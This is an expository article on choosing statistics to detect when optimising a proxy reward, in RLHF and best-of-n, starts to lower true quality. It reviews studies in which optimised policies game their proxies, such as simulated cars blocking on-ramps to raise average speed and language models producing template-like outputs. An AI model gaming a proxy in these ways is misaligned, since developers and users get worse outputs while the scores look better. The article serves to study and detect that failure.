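# Choosing a dependence measure to detect when optimising a proxy reward starts to harm true quality

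## What are the proxy, the true quality and the dependence between them?

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for something harder to measure. AI developers use these scores because training involves scoring a very large number of outputs, and careful human judgement of each one would cost too much. The substitution works up to a point, but if an optimiser pushes the score high enough, the outputs often start to get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this stage over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

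A developer who knew the true quality at every step would stop optimising when it peaked. In practice, the developer has a limited number of paired measurements of proxy reward and true quality, and wants a statistic that shows whether the relation between them still holds. Statisticians have proposed many such statistics, called measures of dependence. Choosing one is difficult because a measure can show that two quantities are related without showing that the relation has changed direction.

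### A language model and its reward model

The standard case is a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe for statisticians. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a single number $r$, and under the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

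$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

That number is the proxy reward, but other proxies are also used. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a language model grades each output against a written rubric. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) deliberately uses a crude proxy for legal questions, which counts citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer is right.

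True quality is whatever the developers want the proxy to track, and a gold label is one measurement of it for one output. Gold labels from people are expensive, and a study of over-optimisation needs many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90% of the pairs to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

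A gold reward of this kind is itself a model's output, and it can fail in the same way as the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also used a large reward model as the true reward in their chatbot experiment. They chose not to train a policy directly on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

### Optimising against the score

A developer can use a reward model to optimise in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Best-of-n leaves the parameters unchanged. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

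Whatever produces the outputs, whether a trained model or a model plus a selection rule, goes by the name of a policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before any optimisation against the proxy, and the current policy $\pi$ is what the optimisation has reached so far. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

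The KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over outputs $y$ sampled from the current policy, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of $y$ under the current and reference policies. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy concentrates on outputs that were rare under the reference policy. For best-of-n, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$ if ties in score are negligible, which is about 0.2 for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

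Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the model near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak in true quality and to decline from it. KL therefore works well for ordering the stages of one run but poorly for comparing two methods.

A proxy that predicts human choices well can still go wrong under optimisation, which Liu and colleagues explain by distribution shift. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, and the model's accuracy on the training responses does not guarantee accuracy on the new ones.

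The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly worded as a warning that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. The name comes from a paper on British monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 and reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). His own version was that observed statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. This version fits the present problem better, since a correlation between proxy and quality is such a regularity. Neither version indicates how soon the collapse comes. With reward models, true quality typically rises for a while before it falls, so its curve is an inverted U.

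### Independence, correlation and measures of dependence

Write X for the proxy reward of an output and Y for its true quality. The two are independent if, for all values x and y,

$$P(X \le x,\; Y \le y) = P(X \le x)\,P(Y \le y).$$

Knowing an output's score would then not help you guess its quality. Any departure from this equation, whatever its shape, is dependence.

The Pearson correlation is narrower. It is the covariance of the two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations:

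$$\rho(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mathbb{E}X)(Y-\mathbb{E}Y)\big]}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}.$$

We estimate the correlation from data by replacing the expectations with averages over the observed pairs. It lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the points, so a positive correlation means quality tends to rise with the score. Shifting or stretching either scale leaves it unchanged, which is convenient for reward models because their scores have no natural zero.

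Independent variables with finite, positive variances have zero correlation, but zero correlation does not imply independence. The textbook counterexample is $Y = X^2$ with X distributed symmetrically around zero. X determines Y completely, yet the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[X^3] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 0$, because the falling left half of the parabola cancels the rising right half. Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018), in *Statistical dependence*, simulated 500 points from this relation with some noise added and got a Pearson correlation of −0.001. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, which use only the ranks of the data, were also near zero, at −0.03 and −0.02. Zero correlation does imply independence when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, but variables related by an inverted U, which is this parabola turned upside down, are not jointly Gaussian.

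A measure of dependence, in the strict sense, is a number whose population value (its value with unlimited data) is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Pearson's correlation does not meet this definition because it can be zero even when the variables are dependent. Maximal correlation, the highest Pearson correlation obtainable after transforming both variables by any functions, does meet it. However, maximal correlation has no sign, so it equals 1 whether quality always rises or always falls as the score increases.

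### Three sets of pairs

All of these definitions apply to a given set of (proxy, true) pairs, and an optimisation run yields at least three such sets. Suppose a developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. For best-of-n, each value of n can be treated as a checkpoint.

One-policy pairs come from a single checkpoint, and each pair is the proxy reward and gold label of one output. A correlation across these pairs shows whether that policy's higher-scoring outputs tend to be better. Laidlaw and colleagues use such pairs to define a proxy: a score counts as one only if it correlates positively with true reward on behaviour sampled from a reference policy. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is a short total commute. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed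 goes with shorter commutes. The policy optimised for speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The correlation had been measured on ordinary driving, which the new policy no longer produced.

When the pairs come from one policy, the correlation can be computed either across all prompts or within each prompt and then averaged. A reward model learns only differences between responses to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may have different baselines. Best-of-n also compares only responses to the same prompt. Averaging within-prompt correlations avoids the baseline problem but requires several gold labels per prompt.

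Averaging over each checkpoint gives one pair of values per checkpoint, the mean proxy reward and the mean true quality. The correlation across these pairs shows whether quality rose or fell overall as optimisation proceeded. The inverted U is usually a plot of such averages. Gao and colleagues plot them against KL divergence, and Wang and colleagues against the training step. There are usually few checkpoints, and each is trained from the one before, so the usual significance tests, which assume independent pairs, do not directly apply.

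Pooled pairs combine individual outputs from many checkpoints. Sahoo and Shenk computed a Pearson correlation on such pairs over a moving window of their training stream, so each value mixed outputs from successive versions of the model. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02, while the proxy reward rose steadily and accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50% before training to 7% afterwards.

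A small example shows how far apart the three can be. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) imagines a model with only three possible outputs. Output A has true quality 0.9 and proxy reward 0.62, B has 0.6 and 0.48, and C has 0.4 and 0.64. C is the worst output, has the highest score, and is rare under the reference policy. Suppose that "rare" means 1%, with A and B at 49.5% each. Best-of-n then gives these values:

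| n | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | Pearson correlation among the selected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.817 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.862 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.621 | 0.860 | −0.43 |
| 16 | 0.623 | 0.826 | −1.00 |
| 32 | 0.626 | 0.762 | −1.00 |
| 64 | 0.629 | 0.663 | −1.00 |
| 128 | 0.634 | 0.538 | −1.00 |
| 256 | 0.638 | 0.438 | −1.00 |

True quality peaks at n = 5, and over-optimisation in the sense of Aouad and colleagues starts there. (Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for a true reward below the reference policy's, which here takes until n = 37.)

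On one-policy pairs from the reference policy, the correlation between the proxy and true quality is 0.94, which is high but does not predict the later reversal. By n = 16 it is close to −1, because B has almost disappeared and the proxy ranks A and C in the wrong order. The nine checkpoint averages have a correlation of −0.41, but this depends heavily on where the run stops, since the first three alone give 0.999. Pooling equal numbers of outputs from all nine stages gives −0.04, which makes the proxy and true quality appear unrelated.

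The pooled figure is so small because two opposite effects nearly cancel. If T is the checkpoint that an output came from, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid T)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid T],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance within a checkpoint, here +0.0011, and the second is the covariance of the checkpoint averages, here −0.0015. The dependence between proxy reward and true quality never weakens, because each proxy score belongs to exactly one output and so determines true quality completely at every n. Maximal correlation would therefore be 1 in every row of the table.

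Researchers who test automatic scores for translations and summaries also have to choose which pairs of scores to correlate. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranks 32 automatic metrics by their correlation with human scores, varying both the coefficient (Pearson, Spearman or Kendall) and the grouping of the pairs (within each system, between system averages, everything pooled, and so on). Changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing the coefficient did. The systems were separate models rather than stages of one optimisation, so the result carries over only loosely, but it suggests choosing the pairs before the coefficient.

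A proxy can correlate with true quality much more strongly across averages than across single outputs. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites 2018 data in which BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, correlated with human judgement above 0.9 across system averages but below 0.5 across single sentences. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores, which is also why an inverted U can be clear in checkpoint averages but nearly invisible in a scatter plot of single outputs.

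## How does true quality change as the proxy is optimised?

Plotting each checkpoint's mean true quality against the amount of optimisation gives a curve for the run. Its shape determines what a warning statistic must detect and how much time a developer has to react. The inverted U is the best-known shape, but in other experiments true quality levelled off, collapsed suddenly or hardly rose at all.

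### The smooth bend

Gao and colleagues provided equations for the inverted U. They trained their proxies on comparisons whose labels always favoured the response with the higher gold reward, so the training data had none of the inconsistency of human judges. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, separately using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They set the reference policy's average gold reward to zero, so every later value is measured relative to that policy.

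Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α controls the initial rise and β the later decline. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to the reference policy.

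Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of d at which true quality peaks. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and the gain returns to zero at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so true quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β).

Both curves become simpler if x is the distance as a multiple of the peak distance. The gain, as a share of the peak gain, is then x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever α and β are:

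| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are very flat near the top. If true quality peaks at n = 100, the best-of-n law predicts a loss of less than 1% of the peak gain at n = 200, 8% at n = 1,000 and 26% at n = 10,000. The whole gain is lost at about n = 5 million. A developer who compares average quality at successive checkpoints will therefore struggle to notice when quality starts to fall, because the difference is smaller than the noise in most samples of gold labels. The flatness also means that little quality is lost if an alarm comes late, as long as it is not very late.

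One could try to forecast the peak from the early part of the curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Forecasts for reinforcement learning are more sensitive to errors in the ratio α/β, because the peak depends exponentially on it. If the ratio is 3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 55, but a 10% error in the ratio moves the predicted peak to 30 or 99. The same error moves the best-of-n peak by only 10% in d, or about 20% in KL divergence.

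In the same study, larger proxies had a smaller β, so over-optimisation was milder. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the true quality reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

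The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. On a handful of prompts, the gold reward jumps in both directions as n grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked the right answer, a sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a rambling answer about a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 picked a pothole (0.55).

### Other proxies and other judges

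In that experiment, true quality was a reward model's score, so the bend might have appeared only with such models. Later experiments with other judges make this unlikely.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human preferences. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones. Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the settings allowed a large divergence, win rates peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, so the data support a hump but don't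 settle its exact shape.

More recently, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Rubric Dropout*) used rubric-based training on an 8-billion-parameter model, with medical questions and a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one from another developer graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge, which served as the gold reward, cost 20 times as much, too much to grade every training output. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had lost 21.5 points by step 600. Models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

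The gold judge could distort the curve's shape if its errors change as the policy changes, whereas a constant bias towards strictness or leniency would only shift the curve up or down. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at which rubric criteria the proxy judge wrongly marked as met and at how the outputs changed. Both suggested that the curve's shape came from template-like shortcuts in the outputs rather than from changing errors in the gold judge.

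The strongest evidence comes from questions whose answers can be checked without a judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) ran best-of-n with a general-purpose reward model as the proxy and the correctness of the final answer as true quality. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

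The researchers then made the selection pessimistic. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtracted its prediction error from the score, so that unusual responses lost points. With this penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same combined score still led to a fall from 18.5% to 11.0%, although selecting by the pessimism term alone nearly removed the decline (22.9% to 22.1%). Such a countermeasure can nearly flatten a steep decline, so the quality curve a detector has to work with depends on the selection rule as well as the proxy.

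### Why Gaussian noise alone cannot cause the fall

The obvious explanation for over-optimisation is that the proxy is noisy and that selecting the highest scores selects the luckiest errors. This does happen, but it cannot account for the decline by itself. Suppose that the proxy reward is X = Y + Z, where Y is true quality and Z is independent noise, both Gaussian. Then the average true quality of outputs with score x is

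$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = \mathbb{E}[Y] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

This is a straight line with a positive slope. Best-of-n selects outputs only by their score, so raising the average score of the selected outputs must raise their average quality. If noise and true quality have equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of true quality, however strong the selection. The same is true of any method that reweights the reference policy's outputs by their scores alone.

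The gap between proxy and true quality grows without limit in this model, but true quality never falls. A widening gap is therefore poor evidence of over-optimisation. A developer who stopped whenever the proxy exceeded the gold reward would often stop while quality was still improving.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed must come from noise with a different distribution or from another mechanism. Heavy-tailed noise is one candidate. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores are mostly errors, and the average quality of those outputs falls back towards that of an ordinary output. The researchers attribute most of the fall to distribution shift, which they call extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They did not test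 this interpretation of the β term separately.

### Plateaus

True quality can also stop improving without getting worse. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the gain from M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and that whoever chose the comparisons did not know the rewards or the prompt. Then no policy can gain more than

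$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The formula combines two limits, and both come from the fact that the best of N independent Gaussian draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL budget of K allows roughly the best of $e^K$ draws, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it cannot do better than the best of 2pM draws. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit, so, apart from constants, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

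The first limit agrees with the early part of the best-of-n law, where the gain is roughly α times the square root of the KL divergence. The second limit is new and severe, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

The experiments tested the second limit over that range, with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold reward and fitted various functions of M to that peak gain. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish it from √(log M). Tests on the larger proxies favoured √(log M).

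The law describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. In the theoretical construction there is no fall, because the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Raising such a proxy cannot lower expected true quality, and the curve flattens once the data are exhausted. True quality declines only if the proxy is wrong on average about the outputs the optimiser favours, for example when it gives high scores to unfamiliar responses that it should score as average.

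Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a plateau by changing the selection rule. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected output beats one from the reference policy. They show that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if n is well chosen, but can over-optimise if n is too large. They also give a regularised version whose performance guarantee does not worsen as n grows.

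A plateau and the top of an inverted U look the same at first, because in both the proxy rises while true quality stays the same. Further optimisation is wasteful on a plateau, but past the top of an inverted U it reduces true quality. A statistic that only detects a weakening relation between the proxy and true quality cannot tell the two apart, because the relation becomes negative only in over-optimisation.

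### Four regimes

For best-of-n, it is possible to work out the whole curve from the reference policy. Let u be the percentile of an output's proxy reward among the reference policy's outputs, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average true quality at that percentile. The winner of n draws has a percentile with density $n u^{n-1}$, so mean true quality is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

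As n grows, the density piles up near u = 1, and the very highest scores come to dominate the average. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this structure to sort the possible outcomes into four regimes, according to the slope of g at its two ends:

| Regime | Slope of g at the lowest scores | Slope of g at the highest scores | True quality as n grows |
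|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Zero or positive | Zero or positive | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Positive | Negative | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Negative | Positive | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Falls throughout |

They prove that true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, provided that true quality is bounded and two conditions hold on how optimisation shifts probability towards higher scores. First, for any two settings, the ratio of the stronger one's density to the weaker one's must increase with the score. Second, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the strength of optimisation must also increase with the score. Best-of-n meets both density conditions. HedgeTune, their method for choosing n, relies on this result.

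The theorem is too strong as stated. For example, if $g(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, which is smooth and lies between 0 and 1, mean true quality is 0.42 at n = 1, 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 25 and 0.58 at n = 100, so it turns twice. For best-of-n, mean true quality f has no more turns than g, the average true quality at each proxy percentile. A single peak is guaranteed if g turns at most once. This is plausible for many proxies, but it is an extra assumption, and if it is false, a developer who relies on it could stop at the first of several peaks.

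The slope at the lowest scores is also a poor predictor of how true quality first changes, because best-of-n starts at n = 1, where low scores have no special weight. Going from one draw to two changes true quality by exactly twice the covariance between true quality and the proxy percentile under the reference policy. With $g(u) = u - u^2$, the slopes meet the conditions for reward hacking, but this covariance is zero, so the second draw leaves true quality unchanged and every further draw lowers it. A negative slope at the highest scores, however, guarantees that true quality eventually falls.

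The harmful region can be small. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses, Khalaf and colleagues set the proxy equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where true quality fell as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a softer selection rule beat best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50. At n = 50, the winner comes from the top 5% in 92% of cases, compared with 5% of outputs from the reference policy. In pairs from the reference policy, the proxy would therefore still appear to track true quality, even though nearly every selected output came from the harmful region.

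If true quality declines from the start, the best policy is the reference policy, and there is no healthy period to compare later checkpoints against. A detector that relies on a change from a positive to a negative relation would never raise an alarm. Rafailov and colleagues found something close to this in their 1-billion-parameter model, which showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none when trained with one of the three methods they compared.

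True quality does not always fall, either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised many proxies in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. True reward fell after an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, which was by blending pairs of random reward functions, so it is not an estimate for language models. The result does show that an imperfect proxy can be safe to optimise fully, and that a detector built on the assumption that true quality eventually falls in every run will raise many false alarms.

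### Sudden drops

All the curves so far bend gradually, at least on average, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found much more abrupt drops in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They designed nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained policies of increasing size on each proxy. True reward dropped as the policies grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the drop was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour. They call these sudden drops phase transitions, which occurred even though proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases.

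One of the sudden drops came in a traffic task that again used average speed as the proxy for a short commute. Small policies learned to merge onto the highway while slowing the other cars only slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped their own cars on the ramp instead. Nothing in the smaller policies' results pointed to this, because they had not found the strategy.

These drops appeared between separately trained policies of different sizes, so they do not show that a single run will suddenly collapse. In the one result over training time, for an Atari agent whose proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, true reward rose and then fell. These phase transitions are more relevant to a developer who replaces a model with a larger one and assumes that the old stopping point is still safe.

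There is still reason to expect sharp turns in true quality within a run. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and both the proxy and the true reward are linear functions of the frequencies. An optimiser that always takes the steepest path up the proxy moves in straight lines, changing direction when it reaches a face. True reward changes at a constant rate along each line, and that rate can switch abruptly from positive to negative when the path changes direction.

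Corners are harder for a detector to anticipate than smooth bends. On a smooth bend, the slope of true quality shrinks before it changes sign, so a sufficiently precise estimate of the slope could give some warning. At a corner, the slope stays the same until the turn, so even perfect measurements of true quality up to that point would give no warning.

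## What does Pearson's correlation miss?

Pearson's correlation is the natural first choice for detecting when true quality starts to fall as the proxy reward rises, because its sign shows the direction of the relationship. But it summarises all the pairs of proxy reward and true quality with one straight line, so its value depends heavily on which pairs are included. A correlation over the whole run reacts late because it still includes the early pairs, from when both were rising. A correlation measured before optimisation can be close to 1 even if true quality later collapses.

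### A run worked through

Suppose true quality is $t = p(1-p)$, where p is the proxy reward. Quality rises from 0 to a peak of 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. A developer saves many checkpoints, evenly spaced in p from 0 to c, and measures both quantities without noise. Then p is uniform between 0 and c, so its mean is c/2, the mean of p² is c²/3 and the mean of p³ is c³/4. The covariance is

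$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,t) = \mathrm{Var}(p) - \mathrm{Cov}(p,p^2) = \frac{c^2}{12} - \frac{c^3}{12} = \frac{c^2}{12}(1-c),$$

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho = \frac{1-c}{\sqrt{(1-c)^2 + c^2/15}}.$$

| Latest checkpoint, c | Share of the peak gain still held | Pearson correlation over the run so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.996 |
| 0.50 (peak) | 100% | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 96% | 0.93 |
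| 0.75 | 75% | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 36% | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0 |

The correlation stays positive until the whole gain is gone. It has the same sign as the slope of the best-fitting line, which is the covariance divided by the variance of p. For this curve, that slope is 1 − c, the same as the slope of the line from the first checkpoint to the last. The sign therefore shows only whether the latest checkpoint is better than the first, but the developer needs to know whether it is better than the previous one. Rank correlations have the same problem. Kendall's is 1 at the peak, 0.56 at c = 0.75 and zero at c = 1.

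Pearson's correlation also reacts late when the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, although the exact figures differ. If the proxy rises quickly and then slows to a halt at c, following $p = c(1-(1-s)^2)$ with s the fraction of the run completed, the checkpoints' proxy values bunch together near c. The correlation then reaches zero at c = 0.875, by which time 56% of the peak gain in true quality has been lost.

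An obvious fix is to drop the old checkpoints and use a moving window from a to b. (Sahoo and Shenk used a rolling window on a real run, though on individual outputs.) The covariance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,t) = \frac{(b-a)^2}{12}\,(1-a-b),$$

which changes sign when the window's midpoint, (a + b)/2, passes the peak at 0.5. The latest checkpoint is then half a window beyond the peak. A window of width w has by that point let a share w² of the peak gain slip away, which is 4% for w = 0.2 and 25% for w = 0.5.

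When the latest checkpoint is exactly at the peak, the correlation is 0.97 for every window width, so a developer could in principle set the alarm threshold at 0.97 instead of zero. This only works without noise, because noise in the gold labels lowers the correlation below 0.97 long before the peak.

Noise also limits how short the window can be. Suppose checkpoints are 0.01 apart in p, each measurement of mean quality has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the alarm goes off when the fitted slope is two standard errors below zero. With a window of width 0.2, the alarm typically goes off after 12% of the peak gain has been lost. Halving the window raises the loss to 23% because the slope estimate is noisier, and doubling it raises the loss to 21% because the delay is longer.

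### Correlation before optimisation

Pan and colleagues used four of their faulty proxies to test whether a developer could identify a safe proxy before optimising it by checking that it correlates well with true quality. For each policy size, they took one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another with the highest proxy reward, and computed the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward from 30 simulated runs of each.

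Of the four, only the average-speed proxy in the highway-merging task had a negative correlation. The others had positive correlations, mostly strong ones, yet reward hacking still occurred. The correlation was lower at the trained checkpoint than at the early one, but still high. Larger policies did worse on five proxies: three of the four for traffic, one of the two for the pandemic and the only one for glucose.

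The correlations carried some information, since very highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. However, 30 runs give only a rough estimate. If each run supplies one pair of values and the rewards are roughly Gaussian, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73. This interval is narrow enough to establish a positive correlation but too wide to detect a modest weakening during training.

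The negative result for average speed seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues, who found a positive correlation for the same kind of proxy in a merging task. The results probably differ because Pan and colleagues took their data from checkpoints of the policy in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy that imitates a standard model of human drivers. The correlation between a proxy and true quality depends on which policy generates the data.

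### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below that policy's. They argue that designers choose proxies with some typical behaviour in mind, so it is fair to judge a proxy on that behaviour.

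Reward models pass this test almost automatically. If a model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. All five of the proxies that Laidlaw and colleagues studied passed it too, and all five failed under unrestrained optimisation:

| Task | True reward, reference policy | Optimised without a penalty | Optimised with the best χ² penalty |
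|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column uses a penalty that comes from a theorem. Let ΔX and ΔY be the gains in mean proxy reward and mean true quality over the reference policy, each in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

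$$\Delta Y \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta X - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The χ² divergence, like the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, but it punishes rare outputs much more heavily. (In tasks with many steps, y is a state and action, and π(y) is how often the policy visits it.)

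The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true quality and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the mean of a quantity with unit variance by at most √χ², so the remainder can add at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy. Any further gain must come from true quality.

A given correlation can justify only a limited amount of optimisation. For best-of-n, χ² equals $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If the proxy reward is Gaussian under the reference policy, a correlation of 0.5 rules out reward hacking only up to n = 5, a correlation of 0.9 up to just below n = 60, and a correlation of 0.99 up to about n = 1,000. Beyond these limits, reward hacking may not occur, but the correlation alone can't rule it out.

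A policy can also remain better than the reference policy after its true quality has started to fall. In the three-output example from the first section, where r is 0.94, the bound first turns negative at n = 37, exactly where true quality drops below its starting level. It does not detect the over-optimisation that begins at n = 5.

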